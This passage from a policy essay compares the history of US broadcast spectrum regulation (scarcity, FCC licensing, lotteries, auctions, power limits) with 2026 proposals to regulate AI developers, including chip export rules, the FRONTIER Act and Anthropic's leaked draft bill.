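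DuMont was then the smallest of four television networks. A network needed a station in most of the big cities, and the three larger networks would find it easier to sign up VHF stations. According to Broadcasting Telecasting (1952), a trade magazine, DuMont feared it would have to depend on UHF stations wherever a city had only one or two VHF channels. It therefore proposed a national plan that avoided mixing VHF and UHF in all but one metropolitan area, then a revised plan that gave at least four VHF channels to as many major markets as possible. The FCC rejected both plans.

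A simple case shows the choice the Commission faced. Imagine a cluster of cities so close together that no two of them can use the same VHF channel, and ignore every other limit. Twelve channels can then support twelve stations in total:

- Three cities get four stations each, enough for four networks.
- Four cities get three stations each, enough for three networks.
- Six cities get two stations each, enough for two networks.

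Physics fixes the total at twelve in each case. The FCC wanted as many communities as possible to have a local station, which was a reasonable aim but reduced competition between networks. With equal shares, four networks give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500 and three give 3,333. DuMont's network closed in the mid-1950s, leaving ABC, CBS and NBC. DuMont was also short of money, so the channel plan was probably not the only cause.

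The minimum distances were also partly a choice. A critique of the plan in Broadcasting Telecasting called them a convenient "simple rule" that confined local stations to 1,274 listed cities, and complained that the FCC had never claimed its plan used the channels efficiently. Much of the UHF band stayed nearly empty for years. By 1970 it had so few stations that the FCC set aside 115 megahertz of it for cellular telephones, according to Hazlett and colleagues' work on cellular networks. The FCC soon cut that to 40 megahertz and awarded no cellular licenses until 1984. During this time, television stations could not use their channels for anything else.

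John Berresford (2005), in *The Scarcity Rationale for Regulating Traditional Broadcasting*, a paper for the FCC's Media Bureau, concluded that the rationale was no longer valid. Lower courts still have to follow the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Red Lion*, which relied on it. *An Economic Theory of Censorship* quotes a 2002 opinion in which the D.C. Circuit declined to reject the rationale "even if it no longer makes sense". The law professor Catherine Cameron (2024), in *It's Time to End the Zombie Reign of Red Lion Broadcasting*, wants the Supreme Court to overrule the decision. She fears that legislators will otherwise cite some new kind of scarcity to regulate speech on the internet. A claim that AI is scarce could also be used to justify regulating speech.

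### Duties in return for legal privileges

In *The Myth of Scarcity in the Broadcasting Sector* (2024), Pauline Trouillard accepts most of the criticism but still defends the regulation. She uses a park bench to distinguish scarcity from interference. Two people who try to sit in the same place will collide even if the park is full of empty benches, which justifies only a rule about who sits where. Interference can likewise justify technical rules about frequencies, but not a requirement that broadcasters serve the public. She argues that scarcity doesn't justify that requirement either, because newspapers are limited too. By 1970, scholars of very different politics agreed that the country had at least as many broadcast stations as newspapers or magazines.

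Trouillard finds a better reason in the Court's own opinions. Frankfurter compared radio regulation to traffic control but added that the Commission also had to determine "the composition of that traffic". The Court wrote in 1969 that a licensee has no constitutional right to hold the license or to keep a frequency to itself, and that the government may require it to act on behalf of its community. On Trouillard's reading, the government built the market by giving a few companies valuable legal rights and excluding everyone else, so it could ask for something in return. She would extend the idea to internet platforms, which benefit from intellectual property law and from Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Platforms would keep that protection only if they accepted public service obligations.

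The difficulty is deciding which legal privileges justify regulation. Every business relies on property law, and newspapers hold copyrights, yet in 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. If any legal protection were enough, the government could regulate every publisher, much as Coase objected that scarcity would justify regulating everything. Trouillard's argument is strongest for privileges like a broadcast license, where the government gives one company a channel and orders everyone else off it. AI developers have no equivalent. Trade secret law protects private models, as it does soft drink recipes, but rivals are still free to train models that are just as good.

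### Frequencies, chips and model weights

Two things in the AI industry might be scarce enough to compare with frequencies: chips and the weights of trained models.

| | A frequency in one area | An AI chip | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can two users share it? | Not with two strong signals, which spoil each other | Only by dividing its time or capacity | Yes, each can have a complete copy |
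| Can the owner exclude outsiders? | Only with the law's help, since anyone with a transmitter can intrude | Yes, with locks and passwords | Only while the file stays secret |
| Can anyone make more? | No, though better equipment fits more signals into the same space | Yes, at great expense and with long delays | Yes, a copy costs almost nothing |
| Can an outsider measure its use? | Yes, with a receiver | Partly, by counting chips and checking how much electricity they draw | Only if the developer runs the model and keeps records |

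A chip is more like the field in Coase's example than a radio frequency in 1926. Its owner can rent it out by the hour and exclude other users without a regulatory commission. Computing time used by one customer is unavailable to others, but customers don't corrupt each other's results. The supply of chips also grows, though slowly, when prices rise, whereas higher prices could not have added a thirteenth VHF channel. Developers cannot get all the chips they want this year, but Epoch AI found that the world's stock of AI compute had been tripling annually.

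Model weights are not physically scarce. A closed model is scarce only because its developer keeps the file private, and that scarcity ends permanently if the file leaks or the developer publishes it. Running the model at large scale still requires chips, so chips remain a possible point of control even after the weights have spread.

### The November 2026 chip rule

The US government already decides who may have large amounts of compute, at least for Chinese companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has gradually tightened its limits on exporting advanced chips to China since October 2022. The limits depend on who owns the buyer as well as where it is. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements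 Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS took the view that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy certain chips could therefore rent them from a data center in another country.

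A rule in force since November 19, 2026 closes much of that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) sets out its terms. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the limit works out as follows:

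990 × 16 = 15,840 units per chip

12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

That is a low limit by the standards of frontier AI, since Google alone owns the equivalent of millions of H100s. Data centers networked to work as one count as a single site. Sites that were already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licenses for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many buyers with American parent companies.

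BIS influences data centers abroad by putting conditions on the chips they need, much as the FCC influenced the networks in 1941 by putting conditions on station licenses. This works only while those data centers have no good substitute for American technology. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, so a customer might evade it by hiding its ownership or by renting a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centers. Splitting the work this way would make it hard to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would be less of a problem for a company that only wanted to answer its users' questions.

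BIS (2026) justified the rule by national security and did not mention any shortage. The government's rule makes compute scarcer for one group of companies, as the 1952 plan made channels scarcer for would-be television networks. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also put export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. After protests from industry and allied countries, BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the framework, and the November rule removed the control on weights. The control was never enforced, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

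### Which arguments carry over

Unlike radio stations on the same frequency, two companies can run AI models in neighboring buildings, or take turns on the same chip, without interfering with each other's output. The government therefore has no technical reason to grant anyone an exclusive right to operate AI.

The argument from limited supply also mostly fails. Chips are expensive and often hard to get, but so are many things that the government leaves to the market, and high prices encourage companies to make more. Rules about what a model may say on political questions would be the hardest to defend, because similar rules in broadcasting relied on scarcity to withstand free speech challenges. Trouillard's argument might justify some of them if a developer received something exclusive from the government, such as the only license to run a certain kind of system. However, the government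 would then be creating a monopoly in order to justify regulating it.

Arguments based on market power do not depend on a natural limit on supply. ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips. Either could refuse customers no matter how many chips the world eventually makes. Abundance also does not guarantee that control will stay dispersed. Trouillard points out that the Supreme Court declared the internet too plentiful to regulate like broadcasting, and that a few companies came to dominate it anyway. Similarly, millions of people could hold copies of open-weight models while a few cloud companies run most of them.

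Danger is another basis for public rules, separate from scarcity, and Coase's own concession supports it. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack could not have bargained beforehand with every developer whose model might be used against it. When a harm can fall on millions of strangers, private deals cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, and a public rule may be the only practical way to set the limit. If a developer intends to publish a model's weights, the rule has to apply before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterward.

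People worried about market power want more companies at the frontier, however, while people worried about danger may prefer a few that inspectors can watch closely. The scarcity rationale let broadcasting regulators avoid this conflict, because they could treat the number of stations as fixed by nature and did not have to defend it as a choice. AI regulators will have to say how many developers they want and why.

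## Licensing: hearings, lotteries, auctions and proposals to license AI developers

Under American law, nobody could own a frequency, but the FCC licensed people and companies to use one. When several applicants wanted the same license, the FCC at first held a hearing to choose among them. It later gave away some licenses by lottery and sold others at auction. The method affected who made money, how long the public waited for service and how widely control spread.

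### Comparative hearings

The FCC licensed a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and then offered a hearing to a company that wanted the same frequency in nearby Muskegon. The hearing was pointless by then because the two stations would have interfered with each other. In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the FCC had to hear both applicants before licensing either.

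From then on, competing applicants went before an FCC hearing examiner. Each described its owners, finances and planned programs, and the other side's lawyers cross-examined. The examiner wrote a decision, the commissioners could overturn it, and the loser could appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. The criteria developed case by case until 1965, when the FCC issued a policy statement with two aims: the best practicable service to the public and the widest spread of control over the mass media. Examiners compared applicants on these points:

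- **Diversification.** Owning other stations or newspapers counted against an applicant, especially if they were nearby.
- **Integration.** Owners who would work full time at the station got credit, and more if they lived in the area.
- **Programs.** Proposed programs mattered only if the applicants' plans differed substantially.
- **Record.** An applicant's past performance as a broadcaster mattered only if it was unusually good or bad.
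- **Efficiency and character.** Examiners could also consider how well an applicant would use the frequency, and any serious misconduct.

The best argument for hearings was diversification. Unlike an auctioneer, an examiner asked what else an applicant owned and could count it against them. Licenses were free, so in principle an applicant with little money could beat a rich one. Losers also got written reasons that a court could review. Prices were a poor guide to what viewers wanted, since advertisers paid for programs and cared mainly about the size of the audience. Hazlett and colleagues report that even H. H. Goldin, the FCC official who defended the system in 1965, conceded that Coase had "a clear field with no opposition" in calling it less than optimal.

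In practice the hearings were slow and easy to manipulate. James Landis, a former dean of Harvard Law School, surveyed the regulatory agencies for the incoming Kennedy administration in 1960 and found the FCC "incapable of policy planning" and unable to do its work in a reasonable time. In 1958 Commissioner Richard Mack had resigned after House investigators found that he had taken money from a friend who was lobbying him to award Miami's channel 10 to a subsidiary of National Airlines, which won it.

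Applicants also learned to write applications that scored well. Investors would provide the money and give the voting shares to a local resident who promised to manage the station, and the winner could sell after a year. In *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993) the appeals court struck down the integration criterion, because after 28 years the FCC still had no evidence that owner-managers ran better stations.

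Hearings didn't spread ownership much either. The FCC began giving credit for minority ownership in the 1970s, under pressure from the courts. By 1986, according to the Supreme Court in *Metro Broadcasting v. FCC* (1990), minorities owned 2.1 percent of more than 11,000 radio and television stations. When the credit began, other people already held most of the valuable frequencies. It could help only when a new license became available, and existing licenses rarely became available.

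### Renewal and the WLBT case

Until 1981 a broadcast license lasted at most three years, after which the owner had to apply for renewal. Researchers writing in the *Journal of Broadcasting* counted 142 stations that lost their licenses between 1934 and 1978, either through revocation or because the FCC refused to renew. Of these, 64 lost them between 1970 and 1978. The country had about 8,700 stations on average in those nine years, so about 2,900 came up for renewal each year:

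64 / (9 × 2,900) ≈ 0.0025

The FCC took away about one license for every 400 renewals, commonly because the owner had lied to the agency. The FCC had a reason to be lenient, since an owner whose license was at risk every three years would hesitate to spend money on studios or reporters. But an owner who is almost certain to keep a license has little incentive to meet the duties attached to it.

WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, is the best-known exception. A subsidiary of the Lamar Life Insurance Company held its license. In 1955 the station cut off a network program on race relations featuring the chief lawyer of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, and put up a sign that read "Sorry, Cable Trouble". About 45 percent of the people in its main service area were Black.

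When WLBT's license came up for renewal in 1964, the United Church of Christ's communications office monitored a week of the station's programs. Together with two local Black leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert L. T. Smith, it then asked the FCC to refuse renewal. The FCC replied that they had no standing, meaning no legal right to take part in the case. Until then it had heard only from people who could show electrical interference or economic injury, which in practice meant other broadcasters. The FCC renewed the license for one year without a hearing.

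The appeals court reversed that decision in 1966. Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, held that responsible representatives of the listening public could intervene, and called a license "a public trust subject to termination for breach of duty". The FCC then held a hearing, put most of the burden of proof on the challengers and renewed the license for a full term. In 1969 Burger found the FCC's conduct of the case "beyond repair" and ordered it to consider new applicants. A nonprofit group ran the station for most of the 1970s. The FCC did not settle on a permanent owner until about 1980, when it chose a company led by Aaron Henry.

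The case shows that licensing could check an owner, but viewers and a court imposed that check over the objections of the agency that held the licensing power. Removing the owner also took five years, even though its record was unusually bad.

A 1969 case in Boston alarmed broadcasters more. The FCC gave the license of WHDH-TV, which a newspaper company owned, to a rival applicant, partly to spread media ownership. Other stations then feared that anyone could challenge them at renewal by promising better service. The FCC tried to protect existing owners with a new policy, but the appeals court rejected it in 1971. The Commission then developed a "renewal expectancy" that gave heavy weight to a good past record. Congress ended these challenges in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The FCC must now renew a license if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations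 or pattern of abuse, and it may not consider whether another applicant would do better.

### Lotteries

The FCC stopped holding hearings for cellular telephone licenses because it received too many applications. It divided the country into 734 areas with two licenses each, and reserved one of the two for the local telephone company. It held hearings for the other license in the 30 largest markets, and from 1984 it used lotteries, which Congress had authorized in the early 1980s, for the remaining areas.

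A lottery is cheap for the regulator to run, but a license worth millions of dollars attracts anyone who can fill in a form. Companies sprang up that prepared applications for investors with no experience of telephones, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 of them. If each one cost $1,000 to prepare and file, the entrants together spent

400,000 × $1,000 = $400 million

on paperwork that built no towers. Economists call this rent seeking, which means spending money to win a valuable privilege instead of producing something. Hazlett and Robert Michaels used the lotteries as a case study of it in 1993.

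Lottery winners profited, and taxpayers received nothing. In the best-known example, a group that won the Cape Cod license in 1989 sold it to Southwestern Bell for about $41 million. The lotteries spread ownership at first, but it narrowed as winners sold their licenses. McCaw Cellular bought enough licenses to become the largest cellular company in the country, and AT&T bought McCaw in 1994 for more than $11 billion. A lottery can disperse licenses among unrelated owners, but they stay dispersed only if the winners can't sell them.

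### Auctions

In 1993 Congress let the FCC auction most non-broadcast licenses, and the first auction followed in July 1994. Hazlett subtitled a 1998 article "Why Did FCC License Auctions Take 67 Years?", counting from the Radio Act of 1927. Economists designed the format, a simultaneous ascending auction. The FCC offers many licenses at once, bidders raise their offers round by round, and bidding stays open on every license until nobody makes a new bid on any of them. A company outbid in one city can therefore bid in another instead. A 1997 law extended auctions to commercial broadcast licenses, but existing stations kept theirs without paying.

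The FCC told Congress in 1997 that auctions were faster, taking an average of about 230 days to award a license, compared with 410 by lottery and 720 by hearing. According to Hazlett and colleagues, auctions also brought the Treasury more than $230 billion that lottery winners would have kept.

Hazlett considers the auction revenue less important than what the new licenses allowed. In 1970 a television license fixed the service, the technology, the power, the exact channel and the transmitter's location, and required the station to earn its revenue from advertising instead of subscriptions. The mobile licenses of the 1990s let the holder decide nearly all of this within its band and area. Hazlett and Roberto Muñoz argued in 2009 that consumers gain far more from additional spectrum in use than the government collects for it, so holding back spectrum to raise prices does more harm than good.

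The record on ownership is worse. A company that already has customers and towers can usually outbid a newcomer, and Congress asked the FCC to make room for small businesses. In 1996 the Commission reserved a block of licenses for them and let them pay in installments. NextWave, a new company, bid about $4.7 billion for 63 licenses, could not pay, and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC tried to take the licenses back, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2003. By then NextWave had built little, and most of its spectrum went to two of the largest carriers, Cingular and Verizon.

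Large companies could also bid through small ones. In a 2015 auction, two companies, each 85 percent owned by the satellite broadcaster Dish, claimed $3.3 billion in small-business discounts. The FCC refused the discounts after finding that Dish effectively controlled both.

### The limit on mobile spectrum

For almost a decade the FCC backed up its auctions with a direct limit on concentration. In 1994 it ruled that no carrier could hold more than 45 megahertz of the roughly 180 megahertz then available for mobile telephone service in any area. The limit guaranteed a minimum number of owners:

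180 / 45 = 4

Four carriers at the limit would use up the whole supply, so any market in which the FCC had issued all the licenses had to have at least four holders. Officials could apply the rule by adding up each carrier's megahertz, without judging bidders' intentions or predicting the effects of a merger.

The carriers complained that the cap kept them from offering new services, and the FCC came to agree that competition had developed enough to make it unnecessary. It raised the limit to 55 megahertz and dropped it at the beginning of 2003, leaving mergers to case-by-case review. By the FCC's count, the average Herfindahl-Hirschman index for mobile markets rose from 2,151 in 2003 to 2,848 in 2008, equivalent to a drop from about 4.6 equal-sized carriers to 3.5. Prices kept falling for some time despite this concentration, with revenue per minute of calling dropping by about half between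 2003 and 2008. The cap had guaranteed at least four owners only while it was in force, and T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint in 2020 left three national carriers.

The nearest equivalent in AI would be a limit on the share of compute one company may hold. The mobile cap worked out to a quarter of the supply, and Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An AI regulator would have a harder job than the FCC, which set the total number of megahertz itself. The world's stock of compute has been growing so fast that a limit set as a number of chips would soon be out of date. The regulator would also have to decide whether rented chips count toward the owner's limit or the renter's. If they counted only toward the owner's, Anthropic and OpenAI could use most of the world's compute and stay under the cap.

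### Wheeler's verdict

In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), Tom Wheeler drew on his experience running the FCC from 2013 to 2017, when he oversaw more than three million licenses. He called a license first of all "an act of exclusion". He found the federal licensing system anti-competitive because only chosen licensees could take part, and "incumbent-enriching" because it created near-monopolies. He wrote that the duties attached to broadcast licenses had eroded or vanished at the industry's request, and that owners had turned their economic power into political power to keep the privilege.

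Renewal statistics and the 1996 Act support much of Wheeler's complaint. The complaint is weaker for mobile telephones, because the carriers paid for their licenses and their customers got better and cheaper service for years. It applies most clearly to licenses that were free, exclusive and nearly permanent.

Wheeler also doubted that licensing the largest AI developers could control the technology, and compared open-weight models with pirate radio. The FCC uses vehicles that trace radio signals to find unlicensed stations. One station it shut down during his tenure was an ordinary laptop connected to a transmitter in the attic of a Brooklyn tenement. Pirate stations are weaker than licensed ones but can still reach a neighborhood, and Wheeler expected free models to play a similar role in a licensed AI industry.

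Comparing unlicensed AI to pirate radio understates the problem, because someone who runs an open-weight model in a private office sends out no signal to trace. Open models are also close behind the frontier, while pirate radio stayed small. An American licensing agency would have little power over the Chinese developers of the best open models, though it could regulate American cloud companies that run those models for customers.

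### Proposals to license AI

A license, strictly speaking, is permission to do something otherwise forbidden. Recent AI proposals often use the language of licensing, or are accused of it, without requiring such permission. Licensing requires a developer to get approval before it goes ahead, whereas a power to suspend lets it go ahead until an official finds a reason to stop it.

In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to take the license away. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, soon made a similar proposal. Congress did not act on either proposal, and none of the bills or commitments of 2026 goes as far.

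The main bill before Congress in 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts heavier duties on richer developers. The strictest apply to "very large" developers, which have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization to examine its precautions and report at least every six months. The verifier would need a federal license and have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. If it judged that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

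The Secretary could then order the company to stop developing, releasing or even privately using the model. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The procedure has several stages:

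1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after that to decide. The Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary may replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days.
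4. The Secretary may renew the final order, but only on a new finding.

One full finding could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 135 days (45 + 90), which is longer than most frontier models hold their lead. The company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds, and a judge could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Fines for violations could reach $10 million a day. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion by the spring of 2026, or about $82 million a day, so a fine alone might not deter a company of that size. The bill also allows up to 10 years in prison for people who willfully break an order.

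The *FRONTIER Act* reverses the defaults of broadcast licensing. A station's permission to broadcast expired unless the FCC renewed it, whereas under the Act a developer's permission never expires but an order to stop does. The bill licenses only the verifiers.

The bill's chances are uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. It will die if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

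### Anthropic's leaked draft

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress for mandatory independent testing and for government authority to block or delay dangerous deployments (Quartz, 2026). It wanted the rules to cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the *FRONTIER Act*'s threshold, if their developers exceeded a minimum level of AI revenue or research spending. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also called on governments and industry to set standards for the evaluators.

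On October 16, Politico published a bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers. It would have given the government much less power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that to meet the bill's thresholds, a danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, threaten damage on the same scale as in the *FRONTIER Act*, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court and prove its case there.

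The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

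Anthropic's draft had stronger provisions than the *FRONTIER Act* on security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research. Both bills would override state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports for frontier models, but Anthropic's would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June the company had opposed overriding state law without a federal law at least as strong as its own proposal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. After the leak, it promised to rewrite the part of the draft on state law.

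Anthropic had reason to fear officials with broad discretion. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department had put export controls on its Fable model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The Institute for Law & AI called this a "de facto licensing regime" that no statute had created. The *FRONTIER Act* is meant to prevent a repeat by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign government, might still use export controls.

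### Commitments and a speed limit

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. A company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law, although the accord allowed that Congress might later turn the steps into legislation.

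In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The commentator Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of this wait.

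| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they could stop | Test | A license in substance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | A new federal agency | Any work above a set level of capability | Safety standards | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The Secretary of Commerce | Development, release or internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk | No, except for verifiers |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The company itself | Whatever its own controls cover | The company's judgment, with an outside audit | No |
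| Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | Foreseeable, imminent catastrophic risk, weighed against the harm of blocking the model | No |
| Amodei, November 2026 | The government | Risky training, and early use of a much stronger model to build the next | Assessed risk, and a waiting period | Partly, since it acts before the next model exists |

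### Regulatory capture and the case for safety rules

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, favored regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it was asking to slow.

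The charge of capture depends on what the rules would do, not on their supporters' motives. Broadcast licensees captured regulation both by keeping out competitors and by gradually weakening their own obligations. AI proposals differ in how much of each risk they carry.

Keeping out competitors was easy in broadcasting because each license shut everyone else off a frequency. None of the AI proposals limits the number of developers, so a newcomer would lose only what it cost to comply. Suppose audits and reports cost a very large developer $50 million a year. Over the 36 months in which it spent at least $10 billion, that comes to

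$150 million / $10 billion = 1.5 percent

which would hardly decide who can compete. The *FRONTIER Act* spares smaller companies most of the cost, and it lets officials raise the size thresholds but not lower them. Altman's license would have been more dangerous to newcomers, because every developer above the line would have had to wait for the agency's approval, and established companies are better at dealing with agencies.

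Amodei's waiting period is more complicated. A company three months ahead would stay three months ahead, since its rivals would have to wait too when they reached the same point. That suits the leader. But the wait would also make a three-month lead worth less. In Cotra's scenario, with ability doubling every month, that lead is worth a factor of 8. If a 90-day wait stretched each doubling to four months, the lead would shrink to

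2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7

The rule could therefore reduce the danger of one company getting far ahead of the rest, if inspectors could detect a developer secretly using its newest model and if foreign developers waited too. Otherwise it would mostly hold back the companies that obeyed.

The leaked draft suggests capture through weaker rules. Between June and October, Anthropic went from asking for official standards for evaluators to a bill that would have forbidden the Commerce Department to set them. Requiring a company to choose and pay a self-certified auditor would give it the appearance of oversight at little cost. The *FRONTIER Act* is better protected against capture because the government licenses the verifiers and must revoke the license of any that loses its independence. However, it also shields verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a model they approved causes a disaster.

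The case for reviewing models before release is that regulators find it hard to stop something already in use. The FCC almost never closed a station that had an audience and a payroll, and WLBT kept its license for years while viewers and the government argued. A Secretary of Commerce would face much stronger pressure to leave a model on the market if thousands of businesses used it every day. An order to the developer also could not recall published weights. Review before release avoids both problems, but it gives officials more leverage over companies waiting for a decision, which was also a danger in broadcasting.

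The viewers in Jackson had no standing until a court gave it to them, and the *FRONTIER Act*'s emergency procedure has a similar gap. The developer can demand a hearing, appeal an order and apply to have it lifted. State attorneys general can sue a company that breaks the reporting and audit rules. But the emergency section gives people a model might harm no way to request an order or challenge the Secretary's refusal to issue one. If the Secretary were on close terms with the company, the only check would be a verifier whose warning the Secretary could ignore.

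Wheeler favored enforceable standards for all AI, written by a new agency, over licenses for the biggest developers. His favorite example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal and had to meet FCC limits before it could be sold. Any number of toymakers can pass such a test, so it protects the public without creating a privileged group of owners. AI is harder to test because engineers have no way to measure the probability that a model will help kill 50 people as quickly and directly as they can measure a toy's signal. Until evaluators have better measurements, any approval will depend heavily on the judgment of whoever is allowed to give it.

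## Limits on the power of a single station or a single model

Licensing determined who could broadcast, but Congress and the radio regulators also limited how far any one station could reach, whoever owned it. They first divided transmitting power among regions and later capped the power of every station. OpenAI and Anthropic are now debating a similar cap on the capability of a single AI model.

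### Equal shares for five zones

The Radio Act of 1927 split the country into five zones. Southern and western members of Congress complained that the strongest stations clustered around New York and Chicago, and in March 1928 Congress responded with the Davis Amendment, proposed by Representative Ewin Davis of Tennessee. It required the Federal Radio Commission to give each zone an equal share of licenses, frequencies, hours on the air and station power. Within a zone, each state's share depended on its population.

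The zones were not equal to begin with. By the 1930 census, four of them had about 27 or 28 million people each, while the fifth, which ran from the Rockies to the Pacific, had about 12 million. The Commission gave each zone eight of the best channels, which works out as follows:

27.5 million / 8 ≈ 3.4 million people per channel in the first four zones

12 million / 8 = 1.5 million people per channel in the fifth

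A zone or state could also reach its quota under the Davis Amendment at a neighbor's expense. Illinois had more than its share of stations and Indiana had less, so the Commission closed two Chicago stations, WIBO and WPCC, and gave their frequency to a station in Gary, Indiana. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1933. Congress repealed the amendment in 1936 and told the FCC to distribute service fairly and efficiently instead.

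### General Order 40

The Commission carried out the amendment with General Order 40, which took effect on November 11, 1928. The order sorted the broadcast band into classes of channel. Forty became clear channels, each with only one station in the country allowed to operate at night. Clear-channel stations could eventually use up to 50,000 watts. Most of the other frequencies became regional channels, each shared by several stations that were usually limited to 1,000 watts. On six local channels, many stations shared each frequency at no more than 100 watts.

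The strongest stations could therefore use 500 times as much power as the weakest. The Davis Amendment required equality between regions but not between stations, so the Commission could satisfy it by putting eight of the strongest stations in every zone. Clear channels mostly went to well-financed commercial stations, and many of these joined NBC or CBS.

College radio stations tended to get low power, daytime hours or a frequency shared with a commercial station that wanted all of it. Licenses lasted only a few months, so a college might have to send a lawyer and an engineer to Washington repeatedly to defend its hours. The Federal Radio Commission also favored stations with programs for all listeners. In 1929 it wrote that the band had no room for each religious, political or economic school of thought to have its own station.

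The historian Robert McChesney found that 95 stations had ties to colleges and universities in 1927 and that fewer than half as many did in 1930. S. E. Frost's *Education's Own Stations* (1937) counted 202 licenses that educational institutions had received from 1921 through 1936, of which only 38 survived. General Order 40 was one of several causes. Many colleges had closed their stations before 1928 because they could not pay for them, and the Depression cut the budgets of the rest. Still, the order made it harder to keep a small station open, and the FCC did not begin to reserve channels for education until 1938.

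### WLW at 500 kilowatts

Powel Crosley Jr., a manufacturer of radio sets, owned station WLW in Cincinnati. The Federal Radio Commission gave him a six-month experimental license to raise its power from 50 to 500 kilowatts. The Commission wanted to know how much service listeners would gain from the extra power and how much they would lose through interference with smaller stations.

Physics gives a rough idea of what to expect. If nothing absorbs the signal, its strength at a distance *d* from a transmitter of power *P* is proportional to

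√*P* / *d*

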